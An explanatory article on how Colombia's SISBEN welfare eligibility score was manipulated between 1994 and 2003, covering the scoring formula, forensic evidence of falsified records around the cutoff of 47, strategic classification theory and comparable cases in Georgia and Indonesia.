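# The Gaming of Colombia's SISBEN Welfare Eligibility Score

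## How the SISBEN score decided who received benefits

SISBEN is Colombia's system for identifying potential beneficiaries of social programmes. Since 1994 it has ranked households by a numerical poverty score, which public agencies have used to decide who may receive subsidised health insurance and other benefits. In *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, Camacho and Conover (2011) found that after local officials received the scoring formula in 1997, household scores began to cluster just below the eligibility threshold. They interpreted the sudden drop in the number of households exactly at the threshold as evidence of corruption.

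Colombia's 1991 constitution and a 1993 law required the state to direct social spending to its poorest citizens, and that spending doubled between 1992 and 1996. The National Planning Department (DNP) designed SISBEN to identify these citizens and modelled it closely on a Chilean system. The first SISBEN ran from 1994 to 2003. Excluding better-off neighbourhoods, its urban records cover about 18 million people, roughly 40% of Colombians at the time.

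### Measuring poverty without measuring income

Asking people what they earn works badly as a way to find poor households. McGee (1999), in *'Technical, Objective, Equitable and Uniform'?*, studied SISBEN during fieldwork in three rural Colombian communities and concluded that only salaried workers could readily answer its income question. Subsistence farmers eat part of their harvest and keep no accounts. Informal workers in the cities have similar difficulty, and people who know their income may prefer not to disclose it.

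A proxy means test estimates a household's poverty from traits that are easier to observe than income, such as floor material or schooling. To build the SISBEN index, the designers used a survey of 20,000 urban and 5,000 rural households and sorted the characteristics associated with poverty into four clusters. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of several variables that captures most of what they have in common, and rescaled the result to run from 0 to 100. The index was meant to reflect long-term living conditions, so a bad month should not change it much.

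An index of this kind relies on a link between traits and poverty that its designers observed in a survey where the answers had no consequences for respondents. Under Goodhart's law, a measure tends to stop tracking what it stood for once decisions depend on it. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) recounts that the economist Charles Goodhart had monetary policy in mind, where statistical regularities tended to collapse once policymakers used them for control, and that the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the law its familiar general wording. Strategic classification is the study of decision rules applied to people who can change their data in response. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) illustrates it with school admissions. The number of books in a home predicts how well a child will do at school, but if a school selects on that number,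 parents can fill an attic with books that nobody reads.

### The interview and the formula

SISBEN collected its data door to door. Colombia sorts its urban neighbourhoods into six strata by wealth, and the central government told municipalities to interview households in the three poorest. People in richer areas could ask for an interview. Most households were interviewed only once. The form had 62 questions, about 24 of which counted toward the score.

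From those answers a computer program worked out 14 items and gave each a number of points. The web appendix to Camacho and Conover's article lists the points for every possible answer. The items fall into four components:

- Education, worth up to 30.6 points, covers the schooling of the main earner, the average schooling of household members over 11, and the main earner's social security.
- Demographics, up to 27.6 points, covers the share of children in the family, the share of members in work, the number of rooms per person, and income per head.
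- Housing, up to 24.4 points, covers walls, roof, floor and appliances.
- Utilities, up to 17.4 points, covers the water supply, the toilet and the disposal of rubbish.

The SISBEN score runs from 0, for the poorest, to 100, for the least poor. It is a sum of points, so a point lost on the roof counts as much as a point lost on schooling, and no answer changes the value of another. Many items are scored in brackets. Income per head, for instance, has twelve, and a family's points for it change only when the family moves from one bracket to another.

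The formula therefore included income, despite the reasons for avoiding it, and income could add up to 13.7 points, more than any other item. The figure came from a single question about each person's earnings from all sources in the past month. The designers expected people to understate their earnings. When the program detected a gross understatement, it replaced the stated figure with an imputed one no lower than the national minimum wage. DNP was also preparing a stronger correction when McGee interviewed the national coordinator, who demonstrated it on a man reporting 100,000 pesos a month, two-thirds of the minimum wage. The new model assigned him 498,000. McGee thought this excessive, since many Colombians in stable full-time jobs earned less than the minimum wage, and remarked that such a large correction made the question seem pointless.

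### What a score of 47 meant

An urban family qualified for most benefits with a score of 47 or below, the upper limit of the second of six SISBEN levels. The score used different weights for rural families, whose cutoff was about 30 points.

In the 2010 draft of their study, Camacho and Conover used a 1993 national household survey to describe people at different scores. Adults at the eligibility threshold of 47 had 4.8 years of schooling on average, and their families' income per head was 0.15 of the monthly minimum wage, or about US$49 after adjustment for purchasing power. The averages were 2.4 years and 0.11 of the minimum wage for people scoring 25 or less, and 12.6 years and 2.08 times the minimum wage for those scoring 75 or more. Families at the threshold had incomes close to those of the poorest group and far below those of the richest, so many families just above it must also have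 been poor.

Until 2002 the main benefit at stake was subsidised health insurance. In the communities McGee studied, families on the first level received a 95% discount on health care charges, families on the second level received 90%, and families on the third level paid in full. One mother there had a baby with suspected meningitis, and the hospital was asking for 500,000 pesos, or 200 days' pay at the local daily wage of 2,500 pesos. A 90% discount would have cut that to 20 days' pay. After 2002 agencies applied the score to more programmes, including housing improvement, food for the elderly and educational subsidies, though health insurance remained the largest.

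Some scores were also wrong for reasons other than cheating. In one village McGee met a family with land, livestock and a small income from informal dentistry. Their neighbours considered them among the best off, but they scored 21 and qualified. An elderly couple in poor health, who lived on subsistence farming and a run-down shop, scored 32 and did not qualify. The form covered the family's home and electrical appliances but not land, animals or vehicles. The highest scores in the village belonged to the health promoter and the police inspector, the only two residents with a verifiable regular salary.

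McGee then asked villagers to rank their neighbours by wellbeing and compared the rankings with the scores. The rank correlation, which would be 1 for identical orderings, was 0.44 in this village and 0.49 in a second community. In the third, the most remote, there was no significant correlation. The villagers' rankings mostly agreed with one another more closely than with the scores. Results from three small rural communities provide little evidence about the score's accuracy in cities, where the weights were different and wages more common, but they do show that a wrong score is weak evidence of manipulation by itself.

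### Who controlled what

The central government wrote the questionnaire and supplied the program that calculated the scores. Camacho and Conover count both among the system's safeguards, since a mayor could not openly adopt a more lenient formula. Municipalities handled nearly everything else. They decided when to hold interviews, hired or assigned the interviewers and processed the completed forms in their own offices. *30 Years of Social Targeting in Colombia* (Zuluaga and Tejerina, 2025) describes the first SISBEN as a decentralised municipal scheme with limited central monitoring and significant data quality problems.

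McGee documented some of those problems during fieldwork. Municipalities had to pay for the survey from their own budgets, and planners expected an interviewer to cover ten to fifteen households a day, even where homes were far apart. One health promoter had to survey 190 houses on top of her normal duties and skipped those where nobody was in. Another interviewer filled in the forms at home after members of a community refused to take part on religious grounds. Data entry often fell to one person in a busy public office.

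Local officials also controlled the card that proved a family's score. Villagers had to travel to the municipal centre to collect it and pay 1,000 pesos, a charge the mayor had imposed illegally. The father of the sick baby got his card by asking the mayor for it as a favour. The rules entitled him to it, but a family in that position could easily have seen the mayor as the source of the benefit.

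### One household's score

An invented household shows how the points add up and how little it could take to change the outcome. A couple live with three young children in two rooms in a town. Both parents work, and together they earn twice the minimum wage, or 0.40 of a minimum wage per person. The last column shows how an interviewer could check each answer.

| Component | Answer | Points | Possible check |
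|---|---|---|---|
| Education | Main earner completed primary school | 3.4435 | Household's word |
| Education | Average schooling of 4 to 5 years | 2.9947 | Household's word |
| Education | Main earner self-employed, no social security | 0 | Household's word |
| Housing | Brick walls | 7.7321 | Sight |
| Housing | Zinc roof without a ceiling | 3.7779 | Sight |
| Housing | Cement floor | 3.6967 | Sight |
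| Housing | Up to three basic appliances | 2.1435 | Sight |
| Demographics | Three children in a family of five | 0.2237 | Identity papers |
| Demographics | Two of five members in work | 0.6717 | Household's word |
| Demographics | Two rooms for five people | 1.6535 | Sight and identity papers |
| Demographics | Income per head of 0.35 to 0.50 minimum wages | 3.5362 | Household's word |
| Utilities | Piped water | 7.2554 | Sight |
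| Utilities | Toilet connected to a sewer | 6.8306 | Sight |
| Utilities | Rubbish collection | 3.2701 | Sight or local knowledge |
| **Total** | | **47.23** | |

The household misses the threshold by less than a quarter of a point and gets nothing. Suppose instead that the parents report 1.75 minimum wages between them, an eighth less than they earn. Income per head falls to 0.35, which belongs to the next bracket down and brings 2.1828 points in place of 3.5362. The total is now 45.88, and the household qualifies. The program's check on income was there to catch gross understatement and would probably have let so small a difference through. (The family has more cash than most at this score, where the average income per head was 0.15 of a minimum wage. A household that had already reported so little could drop only to the lowest income bracket, which would save it 0.85 of a point at most.)

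Most of this household's points would be hard to lie about. Its building, appliances and utilities supply 34.7 of them, and an interviewer inside the house could see nearly all of these items. Camacho and Conover add that respondents had to show identity cards, birth certificates or similar documents, which made it harder to lie about the family's size and ages. Answers about schooling, employment, social security and income can carry up to 48 of the 100 points, and in a short interview they rested largely on the household's word. Even the visible items could be checked only if the family let the interviewer inside. McGee suggests that some families, ashamed of their poverty, would have seated the interviewer outside, and that others might have exaggerated their schooling, which would have raised their scores and hurt their chances of receiving benefits.

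Bong (2026), in *Strategic Causal Policy Learning with Manipulable Eligibility*, distinguishes pure gaming, which changes the decision without changing a person's underlying situation, from responses that do change it. Underreporting income is pure gaming. A family could also have lowered its score by 3.7 points by actually living on a dirt floor. Real responses can be good in school admissions, where a pupil may study harder, but this kind of response to a poverty score leaves the family in worse housing.

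Municipal data entry staff could also change a household's score. The formula uses income as a fraction of the minimum wage, and staff had to type in that year's minimum wage. If they entered a figure 15% too high, by accident or on purpose, the family's income fraction would fall from 0.40 to just under 0.35, and the family would qualify even though it had answered truthfully.

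## How the scores were manipulated between 1994 and 2003

Staff who altered a family's answers left evidence in the SISBEN database, which stored the answers with the score. It also recorded the date of each interview and the supervisor, coordinator and data entry worker responsible. Camacho and Conover obtained this database from DNP. It holds 25.8 million individual records from 785 of Colombia's 1,120 municipalities, home to 86.5% of the population. They analysed only the roughly 18 million urban records from poorer neighbourhoods. Including the better-off urban neighbourhoods did not change their main findings.

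Most households had only one interview, so the researchers could not track how a family's score changed over time. They also had no true scores to compare with the recorded ones. Their evidence comes from patterns across many families that honest interviewing would be unlikely to produce.

### Interviews before elections

Colombians elected mayors in 1994, 1997, 2000 and 2003. Between 1994 and 1997, the number of SISBEN interviews rose sharply around election time, even after Camacho and Conover adjusted for differences between municipalities and neighbourhood strata. The most noticeable surge came before the 1997 election. There were no obvious surges after 1998, even around the 2000 and 2003 elections.

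Many people initially thought that a SISBEN interview alone made them eligible for subsidised health insurance, according to Camacho, Conover and Hoyos in *Effects of Colombia's Social Protection System on Workers' Choice*. A mayor could therefore please voters by sending interviewers to their street, whatever scores they eventually received. Camacho and Conover call this strategic but not necessarily corrupt, since municipalities were free to choose when to hold interviews and the interviews could be honest. The press also covered a more serious allegation in November 1997, when the newspaper *El País* ran a headline quoting an official's denial that he had exchanged SISBEN cards for votes.

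### The jump at 47

Without manipulation, about as many people should score just below 47 as just above it. Camacho and Conover measured departures from this pattern by estimating the share of people at each score separately on each side of 47, then taking the gap between the two estimates at the threshold. The table gives this gap for each year, apparently in percentage points of the people interviewed that year.

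| Year | 1994 | 1995 | 1996 | 1997 | 1998 | 1999 | 2000 | 2001 | 2002 | 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jump at 47 | 0.033 | 0.080 | 0.080 | 0.024 | 0.868 | 1.209 | 1.422 | 1.683 | 1.565 | 1.547 |

The estimates up to 1997 are tiny and not statistically significant. The drop appears in 1998, grows until 2001 and then stays close to its largest size. If people were spread evenly over the scale, each point would hold about 1% of them, so a sudden drop of 1.5 percentage points is very large.

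Some time after July 1997, DNP explained the formula to municipal administrators in a presentation, which it also distributed as a pamphlet.

Municipalities conducted interviews in different years, so the national figures could have changed because different places were interviewing. Camacho and Conover therefore repeated the estimate, adjusting for fixed differences between municipalities. They still could not distinguish the early jumps from zero, and the jump still grew from 1998 onward.

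### Traces of falsified answers

An official who wanted to lower a score could overwrite the total or change the answers used to calculate it. To see which had happened, Camacho and Conover recalculated each family's score from the recorded answers and compared it with the recorded score. The housing and utilities components matched for more than 99% of households, education for 97.5%, and demographics for only 88.6%. Nearly three-quarters of the demographic mismatches came from income as a fraction of the minimum wage, and they occurred in 720 municipalities. Staff who entered the wrong minimum wage would have caused such mismatches.

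The distribution of recomputed scores also drops suddenly at 47, so overwritten totals cannot account for most of the drop. A false minimum wage cannot either, because the recomputation used the correct one. Most of the false information must therefore be in the recorded answers, but this test cannot identify who put it there, because a family's lie to the interviewer and a clerk's later alteration look the same in the file.

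A few places did clumsily overwrite total scores. The formula's points run to four decimal places, and only two combinations of answers add up to a whole number. Yet four municipalities in the same department, the Colombian equivalent of a state, recorded whole-number scores that the formula could not have generated. These scores averaged 20, and all were below the threshold. Scores of zero are also suspicious, because a family can get a zero only by having the lowest-scoring answer on every item. Most of the zeros belong to 14,354 families in eight municipalities and date from after 1998. In some places, the families' recorded answers could not have produced a zero.

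The best evidence of organised fraud comes from repeated answers. Camacho and Conover looked for families whose scores on all four components matched those of another family in the same municipality and month. They calculated the share of families with such a match, ranked the shares and flagged the people above the 80th percentile, about 415,000. Of these, 97% scored below 47, compared with half of the people in the 1993 household survey. Many scored between 35 and 47. Municipalities had interviewed 91% of the group after 1997.

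Some of these matches may be innocent, because neighbours with similar houses and jobs can get the same four component scores, particularly in a large town. A cutoff other than the 80th percentile would also have given a different total. The 91% is hard to interpret by itself, because it depends on how many interviews overall took place after 1997.

In the most extreme case, one municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods on a single day, and every one of them scored 31. Their answers on schooling, earnings and possessions were identical, and their homes barely differed. The same supervisor, coordinator and data entry worker appeared on all the forms. At the average household size in the SISBEN records, 3.4 people, there would have been about 13,000 households. Even if each interviewer had visited fifteen households, the top of the daily range that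 McGee reported, surveying them all in one day would have taken nearly 900 interviewers. Camacho and Conover think it unlikely that families copied their neighbours' answers or that interviewers sold the answers, because the people came from different neighbourhoods and someone higher up would have noticed 45,000 nearly identical forms.

### Other explanations for the jump

A formula can produce some scores more often than others without any cheating. Camacho and Conover checked for this by counting the combinations of answers that lead to each score. The SISBEN formula allows 384 combinations in education, 1,008 in demographics, 90 in utilities and 480 in housing, or more than 16 billion in total. Around 600 million of them lead to a score of 50, and only one leads to a score of 100. The number of combinations changes smoothly around the eligibility cutoff of 47. This count treats all combinations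 as equally likely, but some are rare in practice, such as having marble floors and no toilet.

Household surveys avoid that problem because they contain the combinations that real families have. They also help test another possible explanation, that the 1999 recession, when Colombia's GDP fell by 4.2%, pushed many families' scores down. Camacho and Conover applied the SISBEN formula to national surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, which covered about 20,000, 9,000 and 18,500 urban households. None of the three shows a jump at 47. In 1994 the SISBEN scores were distributed much like those in the 1993 survey. By 2003 the survey scores had risen, in line with economic growth, while the most common SISBEN scores had fallen.

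The surveys have their own weaknesses. The later ones may have worded some questions differently from the SISBEN form, and none took place in 1999. Because the samples were small, the researchers smoothed the distributions before comparing them. This could hide a modest jump, although they report that the unsmoothed data show none either. The 1993 survey is the most useful for comparison. It was the pilot for SISBEN and had almost the same wording, except for more detailed questions about income, and respondents had no reason to lie because their answers did not yet decide who received benefits.

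There is also little evidence that poorer municipalities started interviewing later or that municipalities became better at finding poor districts. Camacho and Conover weighted a standard municipal poverty index by the number of interviews in each place and month. The weighted index would have risen if poorer municipalities had come later, but it fell slightly, and the change was not statistically significant. Within municipalities, the number of interviews in each of the three lowest official strata stayed fairly constant apart from the election surges. Interviews rose slightly after 2000 only in an unofficial "stratum 0", which covers neighbourhoods without utilities, domestic workers and people renting a room in someone else's home.

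For one large municipality with a clear jump, the researchers used the 1993 population census, which predates SISBEN, to compare the blocks that the municipality visited before 1998 with those it visited afterwards. The later blocks were no worse off in schooling, water supply or toilets. Many municipalities lacked the good location data needed for this check, so it cannot rule out that others moved towards poorer districts. But such a move would lower scores across a wide range, rather than remove people from just above 47 and leave the numbers just below intact.

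Miller, Pinto and Vera-Hernández (2013), in *Risk Protection, Service Use, and Health Outcomes under Colombia's Health Insurance Program*, attribute the general fall in scores to misreporting by households and the pile-up just below 47 to interviewers or officials. A family that hides its television does not know whether its score will come out at 44 or 52, but someone with the table of points can see exactly which answer to change. This division is probably imperfect, because an official could share the table with a family or lower scores far below 47, as happened to the 45,000 people with a score of 31.

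### Whether the formula's release caused the jump

The forensic tests leave little doubt that people falsified scores on a large scale, and that much of the falsification aimed at 47. The evidence that the formula's release prompted this is weaker because it is based only on timing. In the abstract of the published article, Camacho and Conover say that the jump "coincided with" the release. They had no comparison group of municipalities without the formula and could date the release only to some time after July 1997. If DNP had sent the pamphlet to some municipalities a year before others, Camacho and Conover could have checked whether the jump appeared there a year earlier.

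Demand for low scores would probably have grown after 1997 even if DNP had kept the formula to itself. The public was learning that an interview was not enough to qualify and that a family needed a score of 47 or below. That gave mayors who wanted to please voters a reason to offer low scores as well as interviews. The subsidised insurance was also new. Miller and colleagues date its practical start to 1996 or 1997 and describe enrolment in 1997 as still very low.

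The release of the formula probably helps explain why the manipulation was so precise, which rising demand does not. With the formula, an official could work out which one or two answers to change to make a household with a score of 49 eligible. But municipalities already had the computer program that calculated the scores, so a patient clerk could have found a qualifying set of answers by trial and error. The fraud involving 45,000 people needed only one such set. Most likely, the release made precise manipulation much easier just as more people wanted it. How much of the jump would have appeared without the release is unknown.

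Camacho and Conover did not analyse the rural records, which might have provided another test. If officials were using the formula to secure benefits, those records should show a jump at the lower rural threshold and none at 47.

### How many people had false scores

In their March 2010 draft, Camacho and Conover estimated that about three million people had their scores changed between 1994 and 2003. They put the financial impact at about 7% of the health and social security budget and described the calculation as "back of the envelope".

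The draft's figure of three million seems to be the number of people with qualifying scores in excess of what household surveys predicted. It is not a count of records found to have been altered. The draft equates the figure with about 33% of the people who should have qualified according to the surveys, which implies about nine million rightful beneficiaries. That is half of the 18 million people in the urban records, which matches the share who scored below 47 in the 1993 survey. Adding the three million means that about twelve million people seem to have had qualifying scores.

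This kind of estimate counts the whole excess as manipulation, whatever its cause. Some of the excess could have come from families lying to the interviewer, or from interviewers in some places concentrating on the poorest streets. It could also have come from SISBEN's single question about earnings, which probably captured less income than the survey's more detailed questions. SISBEN scores were already lower than the household survey's in 1997, before any jump had appeared at 47, so some of the excess probably had nothing to do with officials using the formula.

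The files contain direct evidence of falsification for the 415,000 people with repeated answers, about a seventh of the larger figure, but the test could detect only crude copying. An official who lowered one family's recorded income and another's schooling would have left no repeated pattern. The true number of people with falsified scores could easily lie between the two figures, and the evidence does not narrow the range much.

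The 7% is even more uncertain because a qualifying score did not guarantee insurance. Miller and colleagues explain that most local governments could not fund insurance for everyone eligible, and that many applied a threshold below the official one. Some people whose scores officials had lowered to 46 may not have received insurance. In municipalities with a fixed budget, those who did enrol may have displaced other families rather than added to total spending. There are also signs of fraud in enrolment. Miller and colleagues cite a 2006 *El Tiempo* newspaper report that some municipalities had more people enrolled in the subsidised insurance than the 2005 census had counted as residents.

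### Consequences for research

The manipulation also undermined the use of regression discontinuity, a natural choice for evaluating the benefits. This method estimates a programme's effect by comparing people just on either side of a threshold. Without manipulation, families scoring 46.9 and 47.1 would have been alike in almost everything except eligibility, and researchers could have attributed later differences in their health to the insurance.

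The comparison fails once someone can choose who falls below 47. Suppose a mayor lowers the scores of families with a sick child. The people just below the threshold will then be less healthy than those just above it, and the insurance will appear to make people ill. If the mayor instead favours well-connected families who were already healthier, the insurance will appear better than it is. A researcher who sees only the official scores cannot tell which has happened.

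Miller and colleagues measured the effects of the subsidised insurance without using the official scores. They calculated what each household's score should have been under the first SISBEN from 2003 and 2005 household surveys, in which people had described their homes, schooling and work to interviewers who were not deciding on benefits. The old threshold still mattered in those years because people who had enrolled under the first SISBEN kept their insurance when the second began. The researchers estimated the threshold each municipality used in practice by finding the score that best separated enrolled from unenrolled people, and compared urban residents within two points of it.

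Falling below the threshold on the rebuilt score raised the chance of enrolment by 25 to 30 percentage points, so manipulation had not destroyed the link between a family's circumstances and its benefits, even close to the threshold. But many people were enrolled despite a rebuilt score above the threshold, or not enrolled despite one below it, so simply comparing the two sides would understate the effect of insurance. Dividing the difference in outcomes by the difference in enrolment corrects for this. For example, if people below the threshold were 5 percentage points more likely to have seen a doctor and 25 percentage points more likely to be insured, the estimated effect of being insured would be 20 percentage points.

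With this method, Miller and colleagues found that insurance greatly increased the use of preventive care, nearly doubling it for some services, and made families' spending on hospital stays less variable. But the method left them with only about 4,200 people from one survey and 3,300 from the other, whereas the official database held millions. They also had to estimate some missing items, such as roof material, and the surveys described families some time after SISBEN had classified them. They expected the resulting errors to make real effects harder to detect.

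Researchers can use the official scores by limiting their samples to records from before the jump. In their study of informal employment, Camacho and colleagues used first-SISBEN data only from 1994 to 1997. According to Miller and colleagues, Camacho and Conover's later work on newborn health similarly relied on one municipality without clear signs of manipulation and on selected others soon after the insurance began. Results from such samples are more credible, but they may not apply to the municipalities where officials manipulated the scores most.

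## Why officials gamed the score, and how well theory explains it

A family gained a great deal from a score of 47 or below, and someone with access to the file could easily produce one. Hardt and colleagues built their theory of strategic classification on this kind of comparison between gain and cost. They describe a game in which one player, Jury, publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people. The other player, Contestant, knows the rule and may change his data before Jury applies it, at a cost known to both. He does so only if acceptance is worth more to him than the lowest cost of securing it.

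Jury succeeds when its rule gives Contestant the correct decision for his original data. It therefore maximises Pr[h(x) = f(Δ(x))], where x is the original data, Δ(x) is the data after any change, f is the published rule and h gives the correct decision. Jury moves first, so it can take Contestant's likely response into account when choosing the rule.

### A worked example

Suppose that eligibility is worth 6 to every household, that each point of score costs 1 to shed, and that the households with true scores of 47 or below are exactly those who deserve the benefit. A household at 50 pays 3 to reach 47 and comes out ahead by 3. A household at 55 would have to pay 8, so it stays where it is. Everyone between 47 and 53 moves to 47, which leaves a pile of households at the threshold and an empty stretch above it. (A household at exactly 53 would break even, and Hardt and colleagues assume that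 it stays put.)

A designer who foresees this can set the threshold at 41. It is still worthwhile for households to lower their scores by up to six points, so only those with true scores up to 47 get in. The decisions are correct, but poor households between 41 and 47 have to game the score to receive benefits meant for them. The table compares these two thresholds with one halfway between them. It assumes that households that would break even lower their scores, and the last column assumes that deserving households are spread evenly between 0 and 47.

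| Threshold | True scores that qualify after gaming | Undeserving households admitted | Deserving households that must game | Average cost per deserving household |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 47 | Up to 53 | 47 to 53 | None | 0 |
| 44 | Up to 50 | 47 to 50 | 44 to 47 | 0.10 |
| 41 | Up to 47 | None | 41 to 47 | 0.38 |

In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, Milli, Miller and colleagues (2019) call the quantity in the last column the social burden. It is the lowest cost each deserving person must bear to be accepted, averaged over all deserving people. They proved that the social burden always rises when a designer makes decisions more accurate by setting a stricter threshold than would be best without gaming. The proof covers a broad class of cases in which larger improvements cost more. They recommend weighing the burden against accuracy, which could mean choosing a threshold like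 44.

The average also hides differences between households. Suppose some poor families know less about the system and give up 2 for each point they shed. Eligibility is still worth 6 to them, so they will shed at most three points. With the threshold at 41, those who score between 44 and 47 lose the benefit, and so does any family between 41 and 47 that refuses to lie. Milli and colleagues show that the burden can fall more heavily on disadvantaged groups, and that the gap widens as the designer pursues accuracy.

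### When officials hold the data

Hardt and colleagues define gaming as using methods that are "not dishonest or against the rules" to gain an unintended advantage, but falsifying a SISBEN record was both. More importantly, Contestant in their game changes his own data, bears the burden of doing so and receives the benefit, whereas in Colombia officials did much of the gaming. They gained political support, and their main risk was exposure. A family could benefit without knowing the formula, or even that someone had changed its answers.

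The effort of falsifying a record also depends little on how far the score is moved. A clerk needs about the same time to enter answers that give a score of 31 as answers that give 46. If each false record takes 2 units of effort and brings the official 6 units of benefit, he will lower a score of 90 as readily as a score of 48. The stricter threshold of 41 then stops none of the cheating and only excludes honest families who score between 41 and 47. Constant effort fits the 45,000 identical scores of 31, since whoever entered them had no reason to aim closer to 47.

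The jump at 47 fits the idea that cheating became harder or riskier the further an official moved a score. An official who altered a real family's file had some reason to change as little as possible, because an inspector could check each false answer against the house. Both kinds of cheating probably took place, perhaps in different municipalities. But if lowering a score had been easy no matter how high it was, officials would have lowered every score above 47. About a third of the people in the urban records still had scores too high to qualify, so something must have limited how many people officials helped.

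### Interviews and low scores as campaign tools

In the election model that Camacho and Conover set out in their 2010 draft, the limit comes from costs that rise ever faster as a mayor cheats more. The mayor has two ways to win votes before an election. He can hold a large share of the interviews just before it, which pleases people who qualify honestly, or he can lower the scores of people above the threshold. His best choices are:

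- p = ψφRb(1 − F) / c
- n = ψφRbF / η

Here p is the share of people above the threshold whose scores the mayor lowers, and n is the share of interviews he holds before the election. A voter values the benefit at b, and the mayor values winning at R. F is the share of residents who already qualify. The costs of cheating and of interviewing rise with c and η. φ and ψ are larger when voters' loyalties and the general swing of opinion vary less, which makes a small favour more likely to decide the result. Camacho and Conover treat ψ as the level of political competition.

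If ψφRb is 0.2, c is 1 and half the residents already qualify, the mayor lowers the scores of 10% of the people above the threshold. If 80% already qualify, he has fewer votes to gain by cheating and lowers the scores of only 4% of those above the threshold. Halving c doubles both figures. Camacho and Conover use the model to explain why officials moved from election-time interviews to lowering scores once the release of the formula had made cheating easier.

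Two facts about Colombian elections seem to count against the model. Mayors could not serve consecutive terms, but Camacho and Conover reply that a mayor's conduct still affected his party's chances and his own prospects of later office. The ballot was secret, so a voter could accept a low score and then vote for someone else, but a mayor could threaten to withhold the family's card or insurance enrolment.

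Vote buyers also had a method called the carousel, which the newspaper *El Tiempo* described in 1998. Polling officials signed each ballot paper when a voter arrived, and only signed papers were valid. The first participant put an unsigned paper in the box and took the signed one to the buyer. The buyer marked it and gave it to the next voter, who cast it and brought back the blank paper that officials had just signed for them.

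### Tests with election results

To test the model, Camacho and Conover measured competition as 1 minus the winner's margin over the runner-up, as a share of all votes. The average margin was about 18% of the vote, and one standard deviation of competition was about 18 points, roughly the difference between an average result and a tie. They used the margin from the previous election because cheating could affect the current one. They measured cheating during the six-month campaign period by comparing the share of interviews with scores within three points below 47 to the share within three points above it. They adjusted for fixed differences between municipalities and for the year.

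A one-standard-deviation increase in competition was associated with a jump about 0.18 standard deviations larger, or roughly 15% more than the average jump. The estimate was 0.17 with a window of five points instead of three.

When they repeated the analysis outside the campaign, they found no significant link in the preceding six months or in the same months one year before the election. This supports the idea that mayors lowered scores to win votes, since generally lax administration should produce a link all year round. But the evidence is thin. The campaign estimate comes from only 132 observations, while the two comparisons have 470 and 480 and must therefore cover partly different municipalities or years. Chance could also easily explain the difference between the campaign estimate of 0.18 and the estimate of 0.07 for one year earlier.

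The tests of monitoring are weaker still. In the web appendix to the published article, Camacho and Conover used the number of community organisations and the circulation of *El Tiempo* as proxies for the risk of exposure. Municipalities one standard deviation higher on either measure had a jump only 0.03 to 0.07 standard deviations smaller. The circulation figures date from 2004, after the first SISBEN had ended. Neither measure varies over time, so the researchers could only compare municipalities with one another, and these may differ in many other ways.

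The model also implies less cheating where more residents already qualify. The estimated link between cheating and the share of poor residents is in the predicted direction in all eight versions of the analysis, but it is statistically significant in only three. In the 2010 draft, it was significant in all eight. Overall, the election results make vote-seeking a plausible motive, but they do not show how much of the manipulation it explains.

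### Households that respond for themselves

In the country of Georgia, households themselves responded to a welfare threshold. McConnell and Millán-Quijano (2024), in *Welfare Eligibility Manipulation*, studied a cash benefit that the government allocates with a proxy means test. Under the 2019 rates, a family of four lost 120 lari a month if its score rose above 65,000. The average household in their sample had a total income of 288 lari a month. Families could ask for a new interview one year after their first.

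Scores from first interviews were distributed smoothly around the 65,000 threshold, but scores from final interviews piled up just below it. The share of families who asked for another interview jumped from about 10% to 30% at the threshold, while interviews started by the welfare agency showed no jump. Families did not respond this way at 57,000 or 60,000, where a family of four lost only 40 lari. This fits the strategic classification game well, since people responded where the gain was large enough to justify the effort. About 45% of the attempts succeeded.

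McConnell and Millán-Quijano compared families' answers in their first and last interviews to find out how they lowered their scores. Families who had asked for an interview were more likely to stop reporting livestock than those whom the agency had chosen to interview again. Their land and the quality of their homes did not change in the same way. The records do not show whether the families sold the animals or hid them. The families who responded to the threshold were more often rural and somewhat poorer than others with similar scores.

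McConnell and Millán-Quijano estimate that manipulation cost about 25% of what the government had initially paid to families scoring between 65,000 and 70,000. They call this a conservative lower bound, but they measure manipulation by requests for another interview, which honest families may also make. A family just above the threshold has more to gain from correcting a genuine mistake than one just below it. A family that has sold its cow because it needed money also has good reason to request an interview. Some of the 25% may therefore have gone to people who were entitled to it.

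*The (lack of) distortionary effects of proxy-means tests* (Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in Indonesia that separated false reports from real changes. The researchers worked with the government on its 2015 census of poorer households, which covered 25 million households and helped decide who received benefits. They randomly assigned each of the 34 provinces to a version of the questionnaire that asked about either flat-screen televisions or the number of rooms. Households knew that the census affected benefits, but the government kept the formula secret.

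About six months later, a separate national survey asked people in all provinces whether they owned a flat-screen television. Reported ownership was 1.7 percentage points (15%) lower where the census had asked about televisions. The survey had no role in allocating benefits, so people seem to have carried over their caution from the census even though it could not help them. A year later the difference had disappeared.

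Banerjee and colleagues also obtained sales figures from a market research firm that covered 85 to 90% of the market for larger flat-screen televisions. If the fall in reported ownership had been real, sales in the affected provinces would have had to drop by 61% over those months. Sales did not drop, and the researchers conclude that at least 96% of the fall came from changes in reporting. Asking a similar question about mobile phone SIM cards changed neither reported nor actual ownership.

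### Goodhart's law and the false records

Most of the change in Colombia was probably also in the recorded answers rather than in how families lived. If families had given up appliances or lived with worse floors to get below 47, the national household surveys should have shown a jump there too. They did not, though they were too small to rule out a few such cases. Work may be an exception, because Banerjee and colleagues cite Colombian evidence that benefits can influence whether people take formal or informal jobs. The SISBEN formula gave people a reason to prefer informal work, since a main earner with social security in a firm of ten or more workers added almost 7 points to the family's score, while a self-employed earner without social security added none.

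In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguish four ways a measure can fail. SISBEN is mainly an example of adversarial failure, in which people exploit the measure for their own aims. Regressional failure needs no cheating, because anyone who selects people on an imperfect score also selects its errors. McGee found an example in a comfortable family with land and livestock that had a score of 21. Causal failure occurs when someone changes a trait without changing the condition it is supposed to indicate, as a family would by removing a good floor. Extremal failure, where a relationship breaks down at unusual values, matters little here because the threshold is near the middle of the scale.

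In Goodhart's original example, the statistical relationship itself broke down. In Colombia, a family's actual flooring, schooling and income may have predicted its poverty as well in 2003 as in 1993, but the versions recorded in its file no longer did. Because the fault was in the records, new interviews by people with no stake in the result could largely fix it. Miller and colleagues relied on this when they rebuilt the scores from household surveys.

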